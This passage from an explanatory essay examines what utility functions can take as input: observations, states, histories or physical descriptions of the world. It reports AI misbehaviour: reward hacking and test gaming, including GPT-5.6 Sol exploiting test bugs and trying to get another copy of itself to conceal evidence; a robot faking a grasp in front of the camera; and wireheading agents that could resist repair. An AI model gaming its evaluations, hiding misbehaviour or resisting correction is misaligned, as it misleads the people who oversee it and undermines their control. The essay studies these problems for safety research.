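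*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a complete proof under stronger assumptions: a tampering action is always available and always earns 1, while a step of honest work earns at most r < 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. An agent that always tampers collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so tampering is always better. With r = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and at most 9.6. The proof holds only for agents whose tampering is certain to work and loses them no reward, and a designer can try to make both assumptions false.

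### Which agents would use the box

Ring and Orseau made a similar argument about an agent with a goal that it can reach only once, such as seeing a full mug. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the box has probability p of producing the right observations in three steps, while making coffee takes ten. Using the box is worth at least p/8 and making coffee at most 1/1,024, so the agent will use the box if p exceeds 1/128, which is less than 1%. The longer it takes to make coffee, the lower this threshold becomes.

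Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It would program the box to produce something monotonous and predict it perfectly. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, whose utility rises as its history rules out more of the environments it might be in. It learns nothing new about the world from observations it has programmed itself, so they argue that the best possible agent of this kind will not consistently use the box.

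The knowledge-seeker's utility is also a function of its history, so defining utility over histories doesn't always lead an agent to deceive itself. The danger arises when the agent can manufacture the observations that score highest. A designer who wants coffee has to give high scores to particular observations, which the agent could manufacture. Hibbard makes the related point that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialised to solve the problem for agents with other purposes.

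A reward-maximiser that uses the box can still see what is happening around it, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone. Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a program that would stop the flow of maximum rewards, they argue that the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. A robot that had fixed its own reward at 1 could therefore have a reason to stop anyone who tried to repair it.

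### Paperclips out of sight

Other objections apply even to a machine that never tampers with its inputs. Suppose the paperclip maker's utility function counts the clips in each camera frame. The designer then has to know what success looks like on camera, which is easy for a tray of clips on a table, but nobody knows what the right picture would be if the goal covers every place the machine could reach. An image can also mislead, because what looks like a warehouse stacked with clips could be a single layer of clips glued to empty boxes.

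Clips also stop counting when the camera turns away. Suppose the machine can see 200 clips, and making another 100 would take ten steps with its camera pointed at the wire. It would lose 200 points per step, or 2,000 in all. If all the new clips fitted into view afterwards, they would add 100 points per step and make up the loss in 20 steps. A machine that heavily discounts future points would keep its camera on the clips it has, while one that gives them enough weight would make more until the frame was full. If the frame holds 500 clips, the machine gains nothing from a 501st, and it loses nothing if somebody melts down every clip outside the frame.

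People who judge recordings are also limited to what they can observe. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots using a score learned from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers told these people to judge only what they saw in a clip. In a task about keeping a pendulum upright, the instructions ranked a visible pendulum that had not fallen above one that had left the screen, even though the one off screen might have been perfectly upright.

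Finally, the sensors themselves can change. A function written for frames of a million pixels is undefined for a frame of four million. The designer could shrink the new frames to the old size, but this won't help if the new camera records heat instead of light. A scratch on the lens might look like a paperclip, in which case removing it would lower the machine's utility. De Blanc's analysis assumes that an agent's possible inputs are a fixed property of its body, and he leaves the replacement of sensors for others to study. So a utility function over observations avoids an ontological crisis only until the hardware changes, when the designer again has to translate the goal from an old set of inputs to a new one.

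### A hand in front of the camera

A robot can make a camera's footage misleading without tampering with the camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the research by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People scored its attempts from video, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. To address this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

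The camera recorded the scene correctly, and the robot did not alter the video. Like the coffee and the dishwater, a hand holding an object and a hand in front of one looked the same from that angle, so any function of the video must give them the same score. Africa and Ting treat this example as reward hacking, which means exploiting a score that poorly captures the intended goal. They count wireheading as the special case in which the agent interferes with the measurement. Training reinforced whatever movements the evaluators preferred, so the robot could learn to put its hand in front of the object without understanding cameras or intending to deceive anyone.

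The same thing can happen with the work of current AI agents. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes shortcuts that researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety noticed when they tested agents on freelance jobs. For instance, an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. A client who looked only at the finished picture could not tell that there was no 3D model behind it.

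### Scoring a run that cheated

The choice of what counts as success can greatly change a measurement. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, uses a measure called the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take people about two hours.

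METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another case, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

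METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the same model. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this review did not change its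 conclusions.

A utility function that took only the test results as input would correspond to the last row, since a submission passes or fails regardless of how the model produced it. METR's usual method corresponds to the first row and requires more input, because someone has to examine what the model did during the run and decide whether the task allowed it. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol has a utility function over test scores, since, as METR notes, the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. But developers who trained a model on those scores alone would be rewarding the runs that cheated.

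### What better sensors and more checks can do

One strong objection is that these are faults of poor measurement. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, and a chemical sensor would distinguish coffee from dishwater. The white lines did fix the problem they were meant to fix, and even an imperfect check can make doing the task a better option than faking it.

Suppose tampering earns 1 if nobody detects it and 0 if somebody does, and honest work earns 0.6. The agent does better by working honestly as long as the checks catch more than 40% of tampering attempts. If the task is so hard that honest work earns only 0.05, the checks have to catch more than 95%. Deducting 9 points whenever the agent is caught would lower that threshold to about 10%. However, the penalty has to reach the agent through an input, and an agent that can rewrite that input can remove the penalty. Adding ten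 cameras doesn't prevent this if they all feed into one number that the agent can change.

Designers can therefore try to keep the measurement out of the agent's control. Africa and Ting tested this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which learned to classify film reviews, do arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition the models graded their own answers and received the grade as their reward. In a second they still graded themselves, but their reward was an outside measure of accuracy. In a third they received the outside reward and gave no grades. When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When it received the outside reward and gave no grades, both were around 0.20.

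Separating the grade from the reward removed much, but not all, of the inflation. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. On the other two tasks, where right and wrong were clearer, the gap was around zero or negative when the grades didn't set the reward. The experiment gave the models an open channel, so it shows what training does with one, but not whether a model would find one unaided. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy it.

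Recent comparisons suggest that developers can reduce this behaviour considerably. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew reports that on a Center for AI Safety test, the probability of cheating was 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Such large differences suggest that not every capable system will cheat whenever the scoring allows it.

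A low rate of detected cheating can mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If future models showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that ruling out such concealment would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

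For some tasks there is no good check to add. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. A computer can check whether code passes a test, but the value of a new evaluation or research direction may take years to become clear, and until then the available observation is somebody's opinion of it.

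Adding sensors can help an agent distinguish situations that used to look alike, but it cannot guarantee that every important difference will affect a reading. Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world and using the readings only as evidence. Even perfect sensors of the present would not be enough for some parts of a goal, such as whether a patient consented to an operation, because they depend on past events.

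## How much time the input has to cover: states, histories and endless futures

A hospital ward has ten sick patients in ten beds. In one history, doctors cure all ten. In another, the patients die overnight and ten healthy strangers move into the beds. If a machine's utility function takes the state of the ward the next morning as its input, and that state records only which beds hold a healthy person, the function must give both histories the same number.

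A designer could add names to the state, but the strangers might be wearing the patients' wristbands. Fingerprints would work better, because the strangers have different bodies. Extra detail about the present helps less when the goal concerns a sequence of events. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, there may be no trace of whether anyone read it in an earlier year, and the surviving records may be false. Ngo credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with another example, in which a musician wants to play a great song all the way through and would not be content to play the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

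Ngo concedes that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so a complete description of the universe today would in theory fix its whole past. But a utility function over states that detailed would have all the problems of a function over histories.

### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, usually scores each step rather than only the final state or the history as a whole. The agent tries to maximise the total reward. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

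Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. In the kitchen, this could be a robot that visits a left mug and then a right mug, and pours coffee or tea into each. You want one of each drink and don't mind which mug holds which. Let c₁ and t₁ be the rewards for pouring coffee and tea into the left mug, and c₂ and t₂ the rewards for the right mug. The four possible totals are:

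- Coffee, then tea (wanted): c₁ + t₂
- Tea, then coffee (wanted): t₁ + c₂
- Coffee twice (unwanted): c₁ + c₂
- Tea twice (unwanted): t₁ + t₂

Both wanted totals have to be higher than both unwanted ones. This is impossible, because the two wanted totals and the two unwanted totals have the same sum, c₁ + t₁ + c₂ + t₂. Discounting the second reward doesn't help, because it shrinks c₂ and t₂ by the same factor.

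The designer can still get one of each by rewarding only coffee on the left and tea on the right, but the rewards cannot express that the opposite arrangement would be just as good.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies can be exactly the best policies under some Markov reward if and only if each state has a menu of permitted actions and the set consists of every policy that keeps to the menus. The designer can then give 0 for an action on the menu and −1 for any other. In the kitchen, both drinks have to be on the menu at both mugs, which also permits coffee twice. A Markov reward can't express "always go in the same direction" for the same reason, since an agent could go north in one place and east in another without leaving the menu. It also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors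 with equal probability the only best policy, because playing rock every time would be just as good.

These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tested, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets the rewards could express. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or shows that none exists. But they proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which kitchen the robot will work in may therefore be unable to choose a reward.

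If the state includes the contents of the left mug, the designer can reward the robot for pouring the other drink into the right mug, which solves its problem. A reward that depended on the whole history would be more flexible still, but there are far too many histories to learn about one by one. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4 histories after one step and about 10¹⁸ after thirty. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) attributes much of the interest in Markov rewards to such practical concerns rather than to what the rewards can express. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long planning problem into single steps.

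### When a sum of rewards is enough

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They began with preferences among lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, they can be represented by a utility function u over histories, and the reward for each step can be defined as the amount by which that step changes u. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a real agent may not have enough memory to compute it.

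For a Markov reward, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a step t comes before one of two continuations, A or B. The axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. The earlier step may shrink the difference between A and B, or remove it, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r gives

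u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and continuation h.

The goal of one coffee and one tea breaks the fifth axiom, because the better drink for the right mug is whichever one the robot didn't pour into the left. Similarly, an operation may be better than no operation if the patient has agreed to it and worse if the patient has refused, so no fixed reward for operating would be right in both cases.

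Risk aversion can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. Its score is its average total minus three times the variance of the totals, a measure of their spread. If it always takes 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is 0.75. If it takes the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1 and its score is 1. The better choice depends on the first reward, so the agent must remember it. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case of this kind and recommend adding the missing information to the state.

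The theorem also covers designers who have their own preferences and observe more than the agent does. For example, a hospital could record each patient's consent and calculate the machine's rewards from that record. The record is correct by definition in the mathematics, but in a real hospital it is a signed form or a database entry. A machine that could forge one would have the same opportunity as an agent with a delusion box.

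### A utility function that fits any behaviour

A utility function over whole histories can express every goal above, but it can also express goals that nobody would recognise as goals. Take any policy π and define

- U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is one that π would choose at that point;
- U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility. This includes a robot that pours your coffee on the floor every morning. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function might return 1 as long as it does whatever it actually does.

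Shah used this fact against a common argument that a very capable AI must pursue some goal in the world. The argument starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, that agents who violate the axioms of decision theory harm their own interests in predictable ways, so strong optimisation should remove any violations that people could foresee. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* summarises Shah's answer: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

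Ngo illustrates the dispute with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Let v be the dollar value of being in each city. The three payments imply:

- v(San Jose) ≥ v(San Francisco) + 50
- v(Berkeley) ≥ v(San Jose) + 50
- v(San Francisco) ≥ v(Berkeley) + 50

Together they make San Francisco worth at least $150 more than itself, which is impossible. If the traveller's utility function takes whole histories as its input, there is no contradiction, because the traveller may enjoy going in a circle. Ngo points out that no theorem requires an agent to care about states instead of histories.

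Restricting the input to states doesn't settle the matter either. The traveller returns slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, so the final state is not exactly the first one. An observer can find a contradiction only by deciding that these differences don't matter, and the axioms provide no basis for that decision. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident in his definitions of coherence over states and over histories, though he stood by the broad argument.

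A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried three restrictions meant to exclude the twitching creature and rejected them all. Requiring a simple utility function would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring a function of world states would exclude them too, because people care about the past and would prevent earlier suffering if they could. Requiring a function that humans can understand might exclude an AI that had worked out the values of octopuses.

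Another weakness of simplicity as a test is that a strict limit on length could admit twitching and exclude human values. "Always twitch" is a very short policy, and a program for the function above needs to be little longer than a program for π. Comparing the length of the utility function with the behaviour it explains is more informative. The three-line function for chess helps predict good moves in an enormous number of positions, whereas the function built from π only repeats the policy. By this comparison, it is reasonable to say that a chess program has a goal and the twitching creature does not, but the difference is a matter of degree and does not follow from the axioms.

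A stronger reply to Shah is that if developers grade a system on its eventual results, training will discourage it from giving up resources only to end up where it started, and will favour behaviour that brings those results about. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He objects only to deriving this from the theorem, and he is right about that. The case for expecting goal-directed AI has to rest on evidence about training and about what people want from machines.

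### Histories that stop

Utility functions over endless histories also have trouble with predictions that stop partway. Some of the programs AIXI considers produce a few percepts and then no more, and the designer cannot filter them all out because no algorithm can identify them all. Wyeth and Hutter study what this means for an AIXI-like agent with a more general utility function.

Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a hypothesis about a sequence of 0s and 1s that assigns probability ¼ to sequences beginning with 0 and ¼ to those beginning with 1, leaving ½ missing. On one interpretation, the missing ½ is the probability that the sequence ends before its first symbol. For an agent, it would then be a chance of death, and the designer would have to assign utilities to histories that stop as well as to endless ones. On another, the hypothesis has only failed to make a prediction, and anything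 might happen next. Wyeth and Hutter handle this ignorance by considering every way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations and using the one with the lowest expected utility.

The choice matters in an environment called "perilous". At each step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to that number, but action 2 has a ½ chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by (½)ᵗ, starting from t = 1.

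An agent that always chooses 1 is safe, and its value is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 has a ½ chance of receiving the first reward, a ¼ chance of receiving the second, and so on. If death means no more rewards, its value is

2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2 × ⅓ = ⅔.

The cautious agent does better. But suppose the missing probability represents ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Even the worst continuation then gives a reward of 1 at every step. There is a ½ chance that the predictions stop at the first step, when the remaining rewards are worth at least 1, a ¼ chance that they stop at the second, when the remaining rewards are worth at least ½, and so on. This adds ½ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ⅛ × ¼ + … = ⅔, for a total of 4/3, so the risky policy now does better.

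| Policy | Missing probability means death | Ignorance, with possible rewards 1 and 2 | Ignorance, with possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 2 | ⅔ | 4/3 | ⅔ |

If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation gives no reward and the two interpretations agree. So the agent's willingness to take a deadly risk can depend on whether the designer has listed 0 as a possible reward, even though this environment never gives it.

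If the missing probability is treated as death, an agent whose rewards are all negative can be suicidal, according to earlier work that Wyeth and Hutter cite, because an early end saves it from further losses. It is also unclear how much a stopped history should be worth when the goal lies outside the agent. If the kitchen robot breaks down after filling your mug, you can still drink the coffee, but the robot's history contains no observation of you doing so. Wyeth and Hutter do not settle which interpretation is right. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

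They also require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history must nearly settle its utility. A goal such as "never spill a drop" fails this test unless later spills matter less and less, because a spill could always come later. Without continuity there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

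### Goals without a ceiling

In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, every continuous utility function has a maximum. A goal with no upper limit can make expected utility itself break down, as de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved under these assumptions:

- The utility function takes the agent's endless sequence of perceptions as its input.
- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero.
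- A program can calculate, from the description of any such environment, a positive number that its probability does not fall below.
- Utility has no upper limit, and for any number, however large, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a higher utility.

The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

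To see why, take a simplified case in which hypothesis number n has probability (½)ⁿ and predicts 2ⁿ paperclips. Each hypothesis adds (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected number of clips, so the sum over infinitely many hypotheses grows without limit. The full proof relies on the fact that short programs can describe enormous numbers. The largest number that programs up to a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function of that length, so again and again the predicted utility outweighs the small probability. More evidence doesn't help, because some environments match everything the agent has seen so far and produce the enormous utility later.

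Suppose a paperclip maker's utility is the number on a clip counter next Friday, and the counter can show any number of digits. The deadline limits the time but not the count, so the theorem still applies. Since the count can't fall below zero, no negative terms offset the infinite sum. The expected number of clips is infinite whether the machine makes clips, sits idle or melts down every clip it has, so expected utility gives it no reason to prefer any of these. If the counter stopped at 99,999,999, the expected counts would be finite and the options could be compared.

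De Blanc thought that defining utility over perceptions might be his most questionable assumption. The theorem does not cover a function of the clips themselves, though he suggested that the argument might extend to some functions with other domains. A designer could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by excluding some computable environments or using an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a similar setting, that a computable utility function has finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

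But putting an upper bound on utility changes the goal. Suppose the utility of n paperclips is n / (n + 1,000,000), which approaches but never reaches 1. A billion clips then have a utility of about 0.999. A machine that had them would refuse any gamble with a 1% risk of losing them all, however many clips it might win. If n were the number of patients cured, the first million would add 0.5 and the second million only about 0.17, as if the later patients mattered a third as much. Replacing the million in the formula with a quadrillion would make the first ten billion patients count almost equally, but the machine would then give up ten billion certain cures for a 1 in 10,000 chance of curing a quadrillion people.

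## Utility computed from a physical description of the world

A machine that maximises the number on a clip counter gains nothing by checking whether the counter is right. A designer who wants clips could instead have the utility function score physical configurations of the world, down to the position and motion of every particle. The machine would still need sensors, but only to infer which configuration the world is actually in.

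An agent of this kind has no reason to deceive itself with a delusion box. Before it acts, it predicts the world each plan would lead to and scores that world. If an agent that values paperclips plans to hold a photograph of one in front of its camera, the predicted world contains a sheet of paper and no additional clip, so the plan adds no utility. The plan may even lower utility, because a machine with a blocked camera will probably make fewer clips.

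### Diamond as a test case

Arbital uses diamond as its example because diamond seems to have a crisp definition. To measure how much there is, you would count every carbon atom that is covalently bonded to (shares electrons with) four other carbon atoms. A diamond maximiser is an imagined machine that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond. Nobody wants such a machine, but imagining one lets researchers study how to connect a goal to the world without also having to decide what is good for people.

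The definition, which counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, is short enough to check against chemistry. In graphite each carbon atom has three carbon neighbours, so a designer who wrote 3 instead of 4 would get a machine that makes graphite. Even with the right number, the function counts some atoms outside diamonds. Neopentane, a gas, has five carbon atoms in each molecule, and the central one is bound to the other four. This does no harm, because only a fifth of the carbon atoms in neopentane count, while nearly all of those in a large diamond do, since only atoms at the surface have too few carbon neighbours. Lonsdaleite, a rare mineral, has the same bonds in a different arrangement and would score as well as diamond. A designer who wants only diamond can add a condition on the arrangement.

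Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* lists other problems that a diamond maximiser would have in a realistic world. For example, other agents might predict its behaviour, so it would need a decision theory that could deal with this. Researchers remove these complications by giving the machine unlimited computing power, sealing its computer off from everything except its inputs and outputs, and assuming that there are no other agents like it. The problem is still unsolved in this simplified form.

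### How AIXI-atomic works

Arbital describes a hypothetical variant of AIXI, called AIXI-atomic, that avoids the problem of finding diamonds inside arbitrary programs. Its designers live in about 1900 and know about atoms but not atomic nuclei. They restrict the agent to hypotheses that simulate a universe of classical atoms in one fixed format. In this format, the number 6 represents a carbon atom and is followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function searches the simulation for every 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

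The technical tutorial *Ontology identification* lets these universes contain up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years. The agent then works like this:

1. It gives each simulated universe a starting probability, with more for simpler ones.
2. It works out what its sensors would receive in each universe. Every universe contains one computer like its own, and a fixed rule converts the simulated light that falls on the webcam into pixels.
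3. It compares these predictions with the frames it actually receives and adjusts the probabilities.
4. For each action it could take, it runs the universes forward and counts the diamond in them.
5. It takes the action with the highest expected count over some fixed period.

Let P(w) be the current probability of universe w, and let D(w, a) be the number of suitably bonded carbon atoms that w will contain if the agent does a. The expected utility of a is

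EU(a) = Σ P(w) · D(w, a),

where the sum runs over all the simulated universes. Suppose the agent can use a large press or a small one. In universes with a total probability of 0.7, the large press works and makes 1,000 units of diamond. In the rest it cracks and makes none. The small press makes 600 units in all of them. The large press therefore has an expected utility of 700 and the small one 600, so the agent uses the large press.

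By 1900, classical physics was already known to make false predictions, such as that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The thought experiment avoids this problem by supposing that the designers have patched their simulation rules to reproduce everything they have observed so far. As long as the agent observes nothing new, it makes diamonds as intended.

### The computer outside the world

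The agent may then come across something its designers had never seen, such as beams of electrons that produce interference patterns. None of its hypotheses directly describes a universe in which this happens. It could keep its ordinary picture of the world and add a special rule for each surprising result, but it would need more and more of these rules. However, a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics.

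An example with invented numbers shows why the agent would come to prefer this second explanation. Suppose each surprising result requires a special rule that adds 20 bits to the length of a hypothesis, while a computer programmed with the laws of quantum physics adds 10,000 bits once. After 100 surprising results, the special rules have added only 2,000 bits and are the simpler explanation. After 600, they have added 12,000 bits, and the computer is simpler by 2,000 bits. If every extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, the agent will now consider the computer 2²⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the special rules.

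AIXI-atomic's best hypothesis is therefore that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum universe and sending the results to the agent's webcam. This is the simplest explanation available to an agent that can consider only classical universes, though it seems absurd to us. Under this hypothesis, a diamond ring in the laboratory is a pattern in the computer's memory. The utility function assigns the ring no value because that pattern contains no carbon atom bound to four other carbon atoms.

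The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do, since we have no idea which actions it would expect to affect that universe. But it would have no reason to make diamonds in our world for their own sake. If it expected that burning every diamond on Earth would add one carbon bond of the right kind outside the computer, it would burn them.

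### Why disbelief works like indifference

Broadening the agent's beliefs to include quantum universes doesn't fix the problem if the utility function stays the same. *Ontology identification* considers an agent that believes in universes with other laws of physics, but whose utility function returns 0 for them because they contain no classical carbon atoms. This agent behaves just like AIXI-atomic.

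To see why, let q be the probability that the second agent gives to quantum universes, and let k be the constant utility that its function assigns to all of them. Suppose the two agents agree about how likely the classical universes are relative to one another. If AIXI-atomic's expected utility for an action is EU₁(a), the second agent's is

EU₂(a) = (1 − q) × EU₁(a) + q × k.

No action can change whether the universe is quantum, so q × k and the factor 1 − q are the same for every action. As long as 1 − q is above zero, both agents therefore rank their options in the same order.

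Suppose the second agent is 99.9999% sure that the universe is quantum, and k is 0. Plan A would create 10⁵⁰ diamond atoms if the universe is quantum and none if it is classical. Plan B would create none if the universe is quantum and one if it is classical. Plan A has an expected utility of 0 and plan B has an expected utility of 0.000001, so the agent chooses plan B, even though it is almost certain that plan B will produce no diamond.

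The second agent has accurate beliefs but a useless goal. A designer who adds hypotheses to an agent must therefore also extend the utility function to cover them, and this omission is easy to miss when the function defaults to 0. A safer design would stop the agent whenever it assigns most of its probability to worlds that its utility function cannot interpret. This would work for the second agent but not for AIXI-atomic, which assigns those worlds no probability and so would never stop.

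### Unknown physics

AIXI-atomic fails because we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, a difficulty Arbital calls "unknown substrate". A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, a proton consists of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. Designers today could write the function in terms of quantum physics, and the agent would not fail in exactly the same way. However, physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and the standard theory of particles does not include gravity. Nobody can yet completely describe the world in fundamental terms, even in principle.

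A utility function can fail when physics changes, even if the new theory agrees with the old one about diamonds. Any successor to quantum theory will very likely have to predict that carbon forms four bonds, just as quantum theory had to agree with the chemistry of 1900. Chemists in 1900 were right about diamonds in most of the ways that mattered to them, but AIXI-atomic still fails because its function is defined over one particular kind of basic object, and the correct theory has no such object. We would simply start counting atoms with six protons, but a machine needs a rule for making that change.

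A utility function that requires complete descriptions also couldn't run on any real computer, because even a mug of coffee contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms. As Arbital notes, a realistic agent would think of an aeroplane's wings as wings when studying how the plane flies, and would think about atoms only when doing chemistry. Its utility function would have to accept descriptions at both levels. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* goes further and rejects the assumption that preferences must be about complete worlds.

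### Coffee and health in terms of atoms

Suppose a designer has the final theory of physics and a computer that can simulate it. If the goal is to maximise diamond, the designer can write the utility function. Someone who wants coffee would still have to define what it means for "me" to "have coffee", because physics does not define it. This is the question mlogan raises in *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*

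Suppose a utility function has to pick out your coffee from a description of the world's particles. The liquid may be the easiest part to define. If you and a stranger buy identical mugs of coffee, nothing in either mug shows which is yours. The difference lies in the café's till, several people's memories and what happened at the counter five minutes ago. The function would have to identify all of this from the particles and give each part the right weight.

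Health is harder because physical similarity is a poor guide to it. One second after a healthy woman's heart stops, almost every atom in her body has the same neighbours as before. Her healthy brother differs from her in the position of practically every atom. A function that scored bodies by their atom-by-atom resemblance to the woman before her heart stopped would rate her dying body far above her brother's. A good function would have to be insensitive to enormous physical differences and very sensitive to tiny ones, and nobody knows how to list which differences matter to health.

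Such a function may still exist. If two worlds with the same particles and the same past must also contain the same healthy people, then health is a function of physical histories, even if it is a hopelessly complicated one. Physical histories contain enough detail to capture a patient's consent and everything else a cure has to take into account, but designers have no way to write the function down.

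More physics would help with the diamond maximiser's problem but not with this one. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, supports separating such difficulties. It argues that researchers have treated ontology identification as one universal problem, although the term covers many problems that vary in difficulty and need different methods.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) asks how a superintelligent AI could safeguard humanity. He takes everything to be an arrangement of elementary particles and asks what "life" and "meaning" are in such an arrangement. He argues that we may need a rigorous answer to how we should rearrange the particles of the universe, and that without one the future is unlikely to contain humans. That follows only if somebody has to state the goal in terms of particles. The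 officials who certified the end of smallpox knew what they wanted without a physical definition of a human being, although they were instructing people who already shared most of their concepts.

### Whether the example creates the problem

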